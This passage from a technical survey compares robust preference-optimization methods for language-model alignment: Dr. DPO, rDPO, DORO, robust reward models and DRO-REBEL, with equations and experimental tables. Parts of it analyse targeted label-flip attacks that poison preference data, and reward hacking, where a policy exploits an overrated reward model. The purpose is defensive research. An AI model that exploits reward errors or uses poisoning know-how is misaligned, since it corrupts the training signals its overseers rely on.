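*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind Dr. DPO) extends the same idea to datasets that rank several responses to each prompt. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking of K responses as a series of choices: the best of all K, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Each response has a score g, equal to β times its log-ratio of policy to reference probability, and at every stage the chance of choosing a remaining response is proportional to exp(g). The ranking loss is the negative log-probability of the whole sequence, which for K = 2 is the DPO loss.

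If the total variation radius is ρ, the observed ranking keeps a probability of at least 1 − ρ, and the worst case gives the rest to whichever ranking has the highest loss:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) · loss of the observed ranking + ρ · largest loss of any ranking

The worst ranking is always the policy's own order reversed, from lowest score to highest, so there is no need to try every ranking (24 for four responses, 3.6 million for ten). The loss is the sum, over stages, of the logarithm of the total of exp(g) over the responses still available, minus the sum of all the scores, which is the same for every ranking. Swapping a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one directly behind it keeps the higher-scoring one available for one more stage in place of the lower-scoring one. This raises the total at that stage and leaves the totals at all other stages unchanged, so the loss rises. Repeating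 such swaps from any ranking leads to the reversed order. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the policy's own order has a loss of 1.16 and the reversed order 7.16. If the observed ranking agrees with the policy, a radius of 0.05 raises its loss to 1.46. With two responses, the formula reduces to TPO's loss.

Wu and colleagues corrupted some of the rankings in UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, by moving a lower-ranked response to first place, then trained Qwen3 models on the data. They compared the models' rankings with clean held-out ones using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

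| Model and share of corrupted rankings | DPO | Ranking loss | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, none | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| 0.6B, 40% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| 0.6B, all | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 8B, none | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 8B, 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 8B, all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

When every ranking had a wrong top response, most of the improvement over DPO came from using rankings at all. This makes sense because DPO's preferred response is then never the best one, while the order of the remaining responses is still informative. A radius of 0.05 raised τ by about 0.04 in this case but by only 0.008 with 40% corruption, and it lowered τ by 0.012 to 0.015 on clean data. A radius of 0.10 did not help in any of the corrupted settings. Some of these differences are within the noise,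 since the paper reports 0.284 in one table and 0.261 in another for the 0.6B model on clean data at ρ = 0.10.

The same experiment includes two reweighting methods, KLDPO and the total-variation method of Mandal and colleagues. Both did worse than plain DPO when every ranking was corrupted. On the 8B model, they scored −0.016 and −0.056, against 0.039 for plain DPO. This is consistent with reweighting increasing the weight of mislabeled pairs, although Wu and colleagues had tuned both methods on a milder kind of noise.

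They also ran the method online, with the policy generating the responses and a reward model ranking them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. For the 8B model with four responses per prompt, the share of the trained model's responses that GPT-4 preferred was 23.8% at radius ρ = 0, 24.2% at 0.02 and 28.9% at 0.05. For the 0.6B model, 0.02 was the better radius, raising the share from 5.9% to 10.5%.

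### When the policy writes both responses

Online training also changes the theory, because the distribution of response pairs now depends on the policy. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, study this case for pairs. They start from SAIL, an online method that uses the DPO loss on responses drawn from the current policy, and let the judge's preference probability differ from its nominal value by up to ρ on every comparison. The worst case is again at one end of the interval, so

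robust loss = SAIL loss + ρβ · average of |h|

where h is the log-ratio gap and the average runs over pairs that the policy writes itself. Since β|h| is |M|, this is DPO-PRO's penalty with the same coefficient for every pair. Unlike TPO's penalty, it applies to margins of both signs, because Li and colleagues assume that every nominal probability is more than ρ away from 0 and 1 and so can move either way. The formula holds for any policy, although their convergence results assume a log-linear one.

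Their experiment fits a seven-parameter policy, not a language model, to choose among 12 fixed responses per prompt. It uses a simulated judge whose probabilities are off by up to 0.075 in favor of a stylistic feature. The penalty reduced the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 and raised the loss under the unbiased judge from 0.6923 to 0.6931. The ordinary policy had not learned much, and the robust policy had learned almost nothing. Its loss of 0.6931 is log 2, the loss of a policy that hasn't moved from the reference, and the average |h| had fallen from 0.49 to 0.0025.

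Adding a plain KL penalty toward the reference gave almost the same result, with a worst-case loss of 0.6933. Li and colleagues also tried choosing the largest radius that lowers the true reward by no more than 0.001. That radius was one-fortieth of the judge's actual maximum error.

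## Telling hard pairs from mislabeled pairs

KLDPO and the other worst-case reweighting methods raise the weight of high-loss pairs. Noise-tolerant methods lower it, on the theory that a pair the policy can't fit probably has the wrong label. One of these is Dr. DPO, which *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced for unreliable preference data. Researchers call both kinds of method robust, and both can be built on a KL ball. In the running example, KLDPO at a temperature of 1 gives the suspicious fifth pair 60% of the weight, while Dr. DPO gives it 4%.

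### Dr. DPO takes the best case

Dr. DPO starts from log σ(M), the log-likelihood of the recorded label, which is minus the DPO loss ℓ. It looks for the distribution Q within a KL radius of the training data that maximizes the average log-likelihood. But maximizing minus the loss is the same as minimizing the loss, so Q is the most favorable distribution in the ball. The full problem is

minimize over policies: minimum over Q with KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ ρ of the average loss under Q

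The algebra is the same as for the worst case in a KL ball, with −ℓ in place of ℓ. Fixing the multiplier at a value β′ and dropping a constant gives

loss = −β′ log[mean of exp(−ℓ/β′)]

with weights proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ/β′). Since exp(−ℓ) = σ(M), each weight at β′ = 1 is proportional to the probability that the policy gives the recorded label. For the five pairs, the weights are 0.30, 0.28, 0.23, 0.16 and 0.04. Their KL divergence from equal weights is 0.14. Within that radius the average loss can be anything from 0.31 to 1.10, and Dr. DPO trains on the distribution at the bottom of the range.

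Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as optimizing against worst-case scenarios. In their toy example, a correct pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a mislabeled one −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, almost all the weight goes to the correct pair, which raises the weighted sum from −1.1 to −0.2, and they say this qualifies as a worst-case distribution. The actual worst case would put all the weight on the mislabeled pair and lower the sum to −2.0. Their theoretical bound has the same problem, because the proof limits how high the average log-likelihood can be for distributions in the ball, and so bounds the loss from below rather than from above.

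The weighting still makes sense for mislabeled pairs. At β′ = 1, a pair's influence on the gradient is its weight times the DPO slope, and this product is proportional to σ(M)σ(−M). It is largest at a margin of zero and shrinks in both directions, so the fifth pair has only as much influence as the second, whose margin is 2.

There is also a neat reason why β′ = 1 tolerates random errors. Minimizing the loss is then equivalent to maximizing the mean of σ(M). If a share ε of labels is reversed at random, a pair contributes on average

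(1 − ε)σ(M) + ε[1 − σ(M)] = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(M)

For any ε below ½, this is the original quantity times a positive constant, plus another constant. The best policy is therefore the same as with clean labels, and finding it doesn't require knowing ε. This holds exactly for a large dataset, but only approximately when the code takes the logarithm within small batches. However, the loss ignores how strong a preference is. If 60% of judges prefer one response, the best margin under DPO is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Under Dr. DPO, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, just as it would if all judges agreed.

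### Dr. DPO with flipped labels

The main experiment uses Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. Wu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a randomly chosen share of the training pairs. They measured accuracy (the share of test pairs that the trained model ranks as labeled) and win rate (the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the model's response over the dataset's preferred one).

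| Method | Accuracy, no flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 63.5 | 61.5 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at every noise level, but most of its advantage over DPO is present without added noise. It leads by 2.6 points with no labels flipped and by 3.6 points with 40% flipped. Wu and colleagues infer from this that HH already contains wrong labels, which is plausible. The win rates are harder to believe. Dr. DPO's win rate rises by 5 points when 40% of the training labels are flipped, and tolerance of noise can't explain why noise would help, so I trust the accuracies more.

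### Correcting for a known flip rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, take a different approach with their method rDPO. They assume that each label was reversed independently with the same known probability ε, below ½. Write ℓ(M) for log(1 + exp(−M)). The corrected loss is

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(M) − ε · ℓ(−M)] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(M) − cM, with c = ε/(1 − 2ε)

where the second form uses ℓ(−M) = ℓ(M) + M. To see why this works, take a pair whose correct label would give a margin of M. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct and the loss is ℓ(M) − cM. With probability ε the label is reversed and the loss is ℓ(−M) + cM. The average is

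ℓ(M) + εM − c(1 − 2ε)M = ℓ(M)

which is the DPO loss on the correct label.

Label smoothing and rDPO both address wrong labels, but they move the margin M in opposite directions, because smoothing adds εM to the loss and rDPO subtracts cM. Suppose 88% of judges prefer a response, which corresponds to a margin of 2, and 20% of the labels are then reversed. The recorded labels favor that response only 73% of the time, so DPO learns a margin of 0.99. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 reduces the margin to 0.56, while rDPO restores it to 2.

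This fits an experiment in which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. It was 0.88 for DPO on the noisy labels and 0.83 for label smoothing.

rDPO doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It pushes every pair harder toward its recorded label, including the mislabeled ones, and relies on the correct pairs to outnumber them. That works when similar pairs share what the model learns. If the model is flexible enough to memorize each pair separately, nothing cancels, and ℓ(M) − cM falls without limit as the margin grows. A run with many passes over the data therefore needs early stopping. The correction also needs more data. In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis the requirement grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which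 is 1.6 at ε = 0.1 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

If the true rate is ε but the code assumes a, the same calculation gives an average loss of

ℓ(M) + [(ε − a)/(1 − 2a)] · M

Underestimating the flip rate leaves some of the noise uncorrected, and overestimating it leaves a reward for large margins. The best margins for the pair with a true margin of 2 and a true flip rate of 0.2 are as follows.

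| Assumed flip rate | Best margin |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.10 |
| 0.30 | None, the loss falls without limit |

Guessing the mislabeling rate too low is safer than guessing it too high, because a low guess gives a result between plain DPO and the right answer, while a high guess exaggerates every preference. If the guess exceeds a limit, here about 0.27, no best margin exists. This limit is lower for pairs on which judges agree more.

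Nobody knows the true error rate. On HH, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best accuracy with 0.1. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. Annotator disagreement gives a rough check. Two annotators who each err independently at rate ε disagree on 2ε(1 − ε) of pairs, so disagreement of 20%, close to the figure from *TaP* in the first section, would correspond to ε = 0.11 if all of it came from errors. Some of it surely comes from differences in taste, so the true rate would be lower.

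A single error rate is also a simplification, because annotators probably make more mistakes on long technical answers than on short ones. An average rate would then undercorrect the technical pairs and overcorrect the rest.

### Errors before training and changes after it

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain that these methods take opposite approaches because they address problems that arise at different times. Distributionally robust optimization addresses a shift after training, when the data represent one population correctly but the model is used on another. The modeler has to choose a model before the shift and prepare for the worst, so the method minimizes over models the maximum loss over distributions. Robust statistics addresses contamination before training, when the data are a damaged version of the population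 that matters. The modeler can then be more optimistic and look near the recorded data for a plausible clean distribution, so the method minimizes the loss over both models and distributions. Dr. DPO solves a problem of this second form, so it belongs with classical robust statistics despite the "distributionally robust" in its name.

Jian and Yang compared seven methods under simulated shifts. They took training labels from a reward model and discarded pairs with very small reward differences, which left few mislabeled pairs. Dr. DPO had the worst average rank on both of their main base models. On the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, its accuracy was 84.2% without any shift and 82.9% after a change in preferences, compared with 88.8% and 86.9% for DPO. Giving less weight to hard pairs whose labels were right seems to have lowered accuracy by about four points.

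The opposite mistake, treating mislabeled pairs as hard ones, is at least as harmful. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Ordinary training was stable, but two DRO methods had lower accuracy that fluctuated widely. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, dropping the 200 with the highest loss in each of five rounds, and both DRO methods became stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods again became much less accurate and less stable.

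### Trimming before taking the worst case

A dataset can contain wrong labels and also differ from the data seen in deployment. To handle both, DORO drops the ⌊εn⌋ examples with the highest losses from each batch of n, computes the worst-case loss over the rest, and takes a gradient step. For the five pairs with ε = 0.2, this removes the fifth pair. The KL weights at τ = 1 on the other four are 0.19, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.36, so the largest weight moves to the pair with a margin of zero.

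The next table shows each pair's share of the gradient factors (the weight times the slope of the loss) under the methods so far.

| Pair | Margin | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | rDPO, ε = 0.1 | Trimmed KL, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
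| 5 | −2 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0 |

Zhai and colleagues advise choosing an ε no smaller than the real noise level. The number of mislabeled pairs varies from batch to batch, which is a reason to set it higher. If 5% of pairs are mislabeled and ε is 0.05, DORO drops three pairs from a batch of 64, but about 40% of batches contain more than three mislabeled pairs, and any it misses get extra weight. With ε = 0.1, it drops six, and only 4% of batches contain more than six mislabeled pairs. But DORO then discards at least as many good pairs as bad ones.

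Trimming also selects suspect examples by their loss under the current model. At the start of DPO all losses are equal, so the choice is arbitrary. Later, if the policy has learned the wrong preferences on a whole topic, trimming will drop the correct labels on that topic and keep the wrong ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) makes a related criticism of DORO, that its filter is a heuristic with no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from data with outliers. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a smoother criterion that is averse to uncertainty without optimizing strictly for the worst case. Its convergence result assumes that filtering removes the destabilizing effect of the outliers, which is the hard part for preference pairs.

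### Random flips and targeted flips

In the label-reversal test from the previous section, Jian and Yang reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels and measured the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on clean test pairs. They reversed either random pairs or the pairs with the largest reward difference, where the right answer is most obvious. They switched off TPO's protection against changes in prompts and groups, leaving only its label penalty.

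| Attack | Best method | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | rDPO | TPO usually beats DPO and is close to Dr. DPO |
| Largest-margin flips, low rates | Dr. DPO is strong | TPO is not yet ahead |
| Largest-margin flips, higher rates | TPO | TPO beats DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO |

rDPO won on random flips although Jian and Yang tried no assumed rate above 0.2. At a true rate of 0.4, that leaves a good part of the noise uncorrected. They also chose every method's settings on clean validation data, which someone with a poisoned dataset may not have.

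What the policy learns first can explain the results for targeted flips. When few labels are wrong, the policy learns from the correct pairs first, so the reversed pairs end up with high loss and Dr. DPO gives them less weight. When the attacker has reversed the clearest 40%, most of the remaining correct pairs contain responses of similar quality, and the strongest consistent signal in the data may be the wrong one. Dr. DPO would then give more weight to the reversed pairs because the policy fits them well. TPO doesn't identify the wrong labels either, but it limits how confident the policy becomes in them.

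### Relabeling a sample

Whether to raise or lower the weight of high-loss pairs depends on how many of them are mislabeled. That can't be determined from the loss, but a few hundred new judgments can be enough to estimate it.

1. Split the data into parts and compute each pair's loss with a DPO model trained on the other parts. A model that has trained on a pair may have memorized its wrong label, which would hide the error behind a low loss.
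2. Draw one random sample from the highest-loss 5% of pairs and another from the rest. Two hundred from each is a reasonable start.
3. Show each pair to five new judges in random order, without the recorded label. Allow ties, and ask for a short reason.
4. Compare the majority verdict with the recorded label, separately for the two samples.
5. Read the disagreements, and break them down by original annotator, language, topic and user group.

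Five judges are worth the extra cost over three. If each judge errs on 10% of clear pairs, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of them with three judges and 0.9% with five. When only a few percent of the sampled labels are wrong, errors by three new judges could account for most of the apparent mistakes.

Suppose the recorded label is wrong for 40% of the high-loss sample and 4% of the rest. The flip rate for the whole dataset is then 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 5.8%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. This is the rate to use in rDPO. The 40% rate describes only the high-loss pairs and would be about seven times too high for the whole dataset.

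A 40% share of wrong labels can make reweighting much less effective. Suppose similar pairs move the model's parameters along the same line, with correct labels moving them one way and wrong labels the other. If a share r of the labels is wrong, each unit of weight moves the policy only 1 − 2r as far as it would with clean labels. At r = 0.4 that is 20% as far, so most of the extra weight KLDPO puts on these pairs would cancel out. If more than half the labels are wrong, extra weight moves the policy away from the true preferences.

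The causes of the disagreements often suggest a better remedy than a new loss. If three annotators made most of the errors, one can relabel or drop their pairs. If a script swapped two columns for part of the dataset, one can swap them back.

| Finding | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| High-loss labels are mostly right, and deployment will contain more such pairs | Small KL or chi-squared ball |
| Errors have an identifiable source | Fix or remove those pairs, then train normally |
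| Errors look random and occur at a similar rate everywhere | rDPO, with the rate set slightly low |
| High-loss labels are mostly wrong, and there are too many to relabel | Dr. DPO, or dropping the highest losses |
| Many errors, and a shift in known groups | Fix what is possible, then reweight whole groups |
| Judges are split | Soft labels from the votes |

### When a minority looks like an error

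Suppose 90% of users prefer short answers and 10% prefer detailed ones, and the two groups send the same prompts. One randomly chosen user labels each pair. Suppose instead that everyone prefers short answers but 10% of the labels are reversed by accident. The two datasets have the same distribution, so no loss function that uses only the recorded pairs can distinguish the two cases.

The methods treat the 10% who prefer detailed answers differently. DPO learns a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, in favor of short answers, which reproduces the 90–10 split. KLDPO at τ = 1 halves the margin to 1.1, as if 25% of people preferred detail. rDPO with ε = 0.1 treats the minority as noise and raises the margin without limit, as if everyone preferred short answers. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 also raises it without limit. DORO could remove the minority altogether if its ε is 0.1 or more. It can be both fair to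 unknown groups and robust to outliers, as Zhai and colleagues claim, only when a group is too large to be trimmed away or the outliers have higher losses than the group's members.

Relabeling can make the same mistake. If the five new judges come from the general population, people who prefer detail will form a majority of the panel less than 1% of the time. The vote would overturn about 99% of the minority's labels and appear to confirm that they were errors.

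Asking the original annotators to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later gives better evidence. If they slip by accident 10% of the time, they should repeat about 10% of those slips, but they should repeat most choices that reflect a real preference. A preference is also more likely to be real if the annotator makes the same choice on similar prompts, gives a reason that fits the choice, or belongs to a group whose other members agree. The new panel should therefore include enough people from each group to count each group's votes separately.

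If the minority's preference is real, raising its weight only partly solves the problem. The KLDPO policy with a margin of 1.1 is less confident but still ranks the short answer first for everyone. Serving both groups requires identifying the user's group to the model, for example by adding a description of the group to the prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues do. The policy can then learn the correct ranking for pairs that had looked mislabeled.

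## Putting the robustness in the reward model or in the policy loss

RLHF trains a reward model before it trains the policy, so a worst-case loss can be used for the reward model as well as for the policy. Mandal and colleagues built and tested both robust DPO and a robust version of the two-stage RLHF pipeline, using the same total-variation ball for each.

### The same worst case in two places

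The usual loss for a reward model r on a preference pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which is the DPO loss with the difference in reward in place of the margin. The robust version computes minibatch weights the same way robust DPO does. A second stage optimizes a policy against the trained reward model, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses from the policy and makes those with high reward more likely.

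If both models can represent any function and PPO finds the exact solution, the two designs give the same policy. The exact RLHF policy has a margin on every pair equal to the difference in reward, which is the identity behind DPO. Each pair therefore has the same loss in both designs, and so does every distribution in the ball. In practice, reward models and policies generalize differently to responses outside the data, and only the two-stage design samples such responses.

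Mandal and colleagues also add a second worst case, over prompts, while training the policy:

maximize over policies: minimum over Q with TV(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ of the average of v(x) under Q

Here v(x) is the RLHF objective for prompt x alone, which equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt), where π_opt is the exact solution. Taking the worst case a second time matters only because prompts share the model's parameters. A policy that could treat every prompt separately would reach π_opt on all of them, whatever their weights.

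Even then, it may pick the wrong prompts. A prompt can have a low v(x) because Z(x) is small, which no policy can change. The preference data don't determine Z(x), because adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt leaves every preference probability the same. Suppose a reward model gives two poems written for one prompt rewards of 5 and 4, and two answers to a medical question −1 and −2. The data support only the difference of 1 in each pair. Yet in a batch of these two prompts with a radius of 0.2, the medical question would get a weight of 0.7, and different constants could give the poetry prompt 0.7 instead. Using only the shortfall β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) would remove the constant, but computing the shortfall requires estimating Z(x).

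### Responses outside the data

A robust reward model still has to score new responses that the policy generates during training, and PPO makes the overrated ones more likely. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model overrates 1% of the reference policy's responses by 5. At β = 1, the exact RLHF policy generates overrated responses 60% of the time, and its average reward error is 3.0, up from 0.05 under the reference policy. Only about 2% of pairs drawn from the reference policy contain an overrated response, so accuracy on held-out pairs would hardly reveal the problem. Reweighting can emphasize those pairs if the dataset contains them, but it can't correct the scores of responses missing from the dataset.

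*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a general bound. If e is the absolute error of the reward model on a response, then for any λ > 0

average of e under π ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log(average of exp(λe) under π_ref)]

In the example with λ = 1, the right-hand side is 2.09 + 0.91 = 3.0, so the bound is exact. Only the KL term depends on the policy, so the possible error grows as the policy moves away from the reference.

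Robust DPO never samples from the policy, so its guarantee covers only the recorded pairs. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two recorded responses a probability of 0.2, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.1 and the other to 0.005. The log-ratio gap rises from 0 to about 3, so the loss falls. But the probability of some other response rises from 0.6 to 0.895, and no reweighting of the data penalizes this, even if those responses are bad. Xu and colleagues leave reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward, to future work.

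### Robust reward models on RewardBench

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B on Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. The reward models and DPO policies used 400,000 pairs, and PPO used 5,000. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows accuracy in percent, with standard errors where the paper reports them.

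| Radius | Gemma, Chat-Hard (5 runs) | Gemma, Reasoning (5 runs) | Gemma, average (5 runs) | Gemma, average (1 run) | Mistral, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 72.7 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 74.6 | 69.1 |
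| 0.6 | 33.6 ± 4.2 | 50.5 ± 5.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 71.8 | 66.8 |
| 0.8 | 37.3 ± 4.0 | 47.4 ± 7.7 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 73.3 | 63.2 |
| 1.0 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

Mandal and colleagues call 0.2 the best radius for Gemma. It raises the average score by 0.6 points, but the standard error of that difference is also about 0.6. Reasoning improves by 4.6 points, with a standard error of 2.4. The clearest change is a loss of 2.5 points on Chat-Hard, the more difficult chat comparisons, with a standard error of 0.7. At the same radius, Mistral also gains 3.1 points on reasoning and loses 5.3 on Chat-Hard. Its average score is lower than with standard training at every radius.

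At ρ = 1, the five Gemma runs average 46.4%, no better than guessing, although a single run in the appendix reached 73.4%. The standard error of 8.7 over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between runs, so large radii seem to make training unreliable, with some runs ending normally and others failing. The largest reasoning gain among the reward models, from 47.7% to 71.1% on a mathematics subset, comes from one run at ρ = 0.4, so it may not be reliable. Over five runs at that radius, the overall reasoning score fell by almost 15 points.

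Further experiments removed one source from the training data. Without HH, the standard reward model scored 75.8% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons outside the training data, and beat all the total-variation versions. But a second standard model, trained on the same filtered data to serve as the chi-squared baseline, scored only 73.6%, so differences of two points between single runs mean little. With the chi-squared ball, average RewardBench accuracy also dropped sharply, from 74.5% at ρ = 0.2 to 67.5% at 0.3, compared with 73.0% for standard training.

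### PPO and DPO policies

For PPO, Mandal and colleagues used the same radius in both stages and multiplied the rewards or advantages by the worst-case weights. (An advantage is a response's reward relative to the algorithm's estimate of the expected reward.) The next table compares the resulting policies with those from robust DPO on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on MT-Bench. Mandal and colleagues don't state how many runs the Gemma standard errors are based on, and they report no standard errors for Mistral.

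| Radius | Gemma PPO, Unified-Feedback | Gemma PPO, MT-Bench | Gemma DPO, Unified-Feedback | Gemma DPO, MT-Bench | Mistral DPO, Unified-Feedback | Mistral DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.8 ± 0.2 | 59.9 ± 0.3 | 60.9 ± 0.02 | 61.1 ± 0.05 | 69.5 | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 59.8 ± 0.4 | 61.6 ± 1.0 | 61.3 ± 0.02 | 61.9 ± 0.07 | 69.7 | 67.9 |
| 0.2 | 59.6 ± 0.2 | 59.5 ± 0.4 | 61.7 ± 0.02 | 62.5 ± 0.05 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
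| 0.4 | 59.9 ± 0.2 | 59.6 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 0.3 | 64.4 ± 0.9 | 71.5 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 59.4 ± 0.2 | 63.8 ± 0.2 | 64.1 ± 0.8 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| 0.8 | 60.2 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.4 | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 63.5 ± 1.2 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| 1.0 | 59.8 ± 0.1 | 59.6 ± 0.2 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 62.5 ± 0.5 | 69.6 | 73.2 |

The PPO scores barely depend on the radius. PPO training took about ten minutes, compared with five hours for DPO, and may have changed the policy very little. These results are therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two designs. On Mistral, standard PPO scored 31.3% on MT-Bench. Robust PPO reached 57.8% at ρ = 0.1, a large gain over a failed baseline but still ten points below standard DPO.

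On RewardBench, a single run of robust PPO at ρ = 0.1 raised Gemma's reasoning score from 45.9% to 55.9%. All of the gain came from the mathematics subset, which makes up half the score and rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, while the coding subsets fell from 77.6% to 73.5% on average. A policy is counted as correct if it gives the better response a higher probability. Longer texts usually have lower total probability, so the 14.1% score may reflect answer length more than mathematical ability. At ρ = 1, the mathematics and coding scores were 44.5% and 67.2%, both closer to 50%, which could just mean that the policy distinguished less between responses.

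Robust DPO has the best results in the paper. At ρ = 0.4, it gained 3.3 points on MT-Bench with Gemma and 4.4 with Mistral. It also gained on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, by up to 3.6 points with Gemma. This is surprising because protection against shift normally reduces accuracy on data like the training set. One possible explanation is that standard DPO had not finished learning after its single epoch, and that concentrating on high-loss pairs sped up learning. Training the baseline for longer would test this. The radius that works for DPO can also be too large for a reward model, because Gemma's DPO policies were still improving at 0.4, where its reward models had begun to fail.

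### DRO-REBEL: regression on fresh samples

Sahu and Wells replace the preference labels with differences in reward. Their method, DRO-REBEL, builds on REBEL, an online algorithm from 2024, and repeats four steps:

1. Sample a batch of prompts and draw two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score both responses with a reward function, and let Δr be the difference.
3. Take several gradient steps on the worst-case average of (h/η − Δr)² over a KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein ball around the batch.
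4. Start the next round from the resulting policy.

In this loss, h is the log-ratio gap relative to the policy at the start of the round, and 1/η corresponds to β. The RLHF solution with that policy as reference satisfies h = ηΔr for every pair, so its loss is zero. Unlike a preference label, Δr also measures how much better one response is. If every regression were exact, T rounds would multiply the initial policy's probabilities by exp(ηTr) and rescale them, which is the RLHF solution for β = 1/(ηT). Forty rounds at η = 0.01, the setting in one of Sahu and Wells's experiments, would correspond to β = 2.5, and more rounds would let the policy move further from the initial policy.

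DPO needs only a fixed set of pairs, while DRO-REBEL needs a reward function that can score any response and enough compute to generate and score new responses in every round. DRO-REBEL also needs the two responses in a pair to differ. Sahu and Wells's theory assumes that the differences cover every direction in the policy's feature space, in every round and under every distribution in the ball. This assumption is harder to satisfy as the policy becomes more concentrated. If one response has 90% of the probability, at least 81% of the pairs are two copies of the same text and carry no information.

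Sampling lets the training data follow the policy, which addresses the main gap in robust DPO, but the reward function can still be wrong, and the robust weights can make its errors worse. At the start of each round h is zero, so the loss on a pair is (Δr)². With KL weights at τ = 1, a pair with a reward difference of 3 gets about 3,000 times the weight of a pair with a difference of 1. If the difference is that large because the reward function overrates one response, training concentrates on the error. Sahu and Wells assume that errors in the reward difference average to zero, which rules out consistent overrating. In two of their tests, they also gave the DPO baselines fresh samples, so those tests don't measure the benefit of sampling itself.

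### Worst cases over the reward itself

Other recent methods apply the worst case to the reward of each response, including responses that are not in the data. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single reward with a distribution, such as the scores from several reward models. An adversary can shift this distribution toward low rewards but pays a KL penalty, which leads to

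effective reward = −β log[average of exp(−r/β)]

This approaches the mean score for large β and the lowest score for small β. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals their mean minus variance/(2β).

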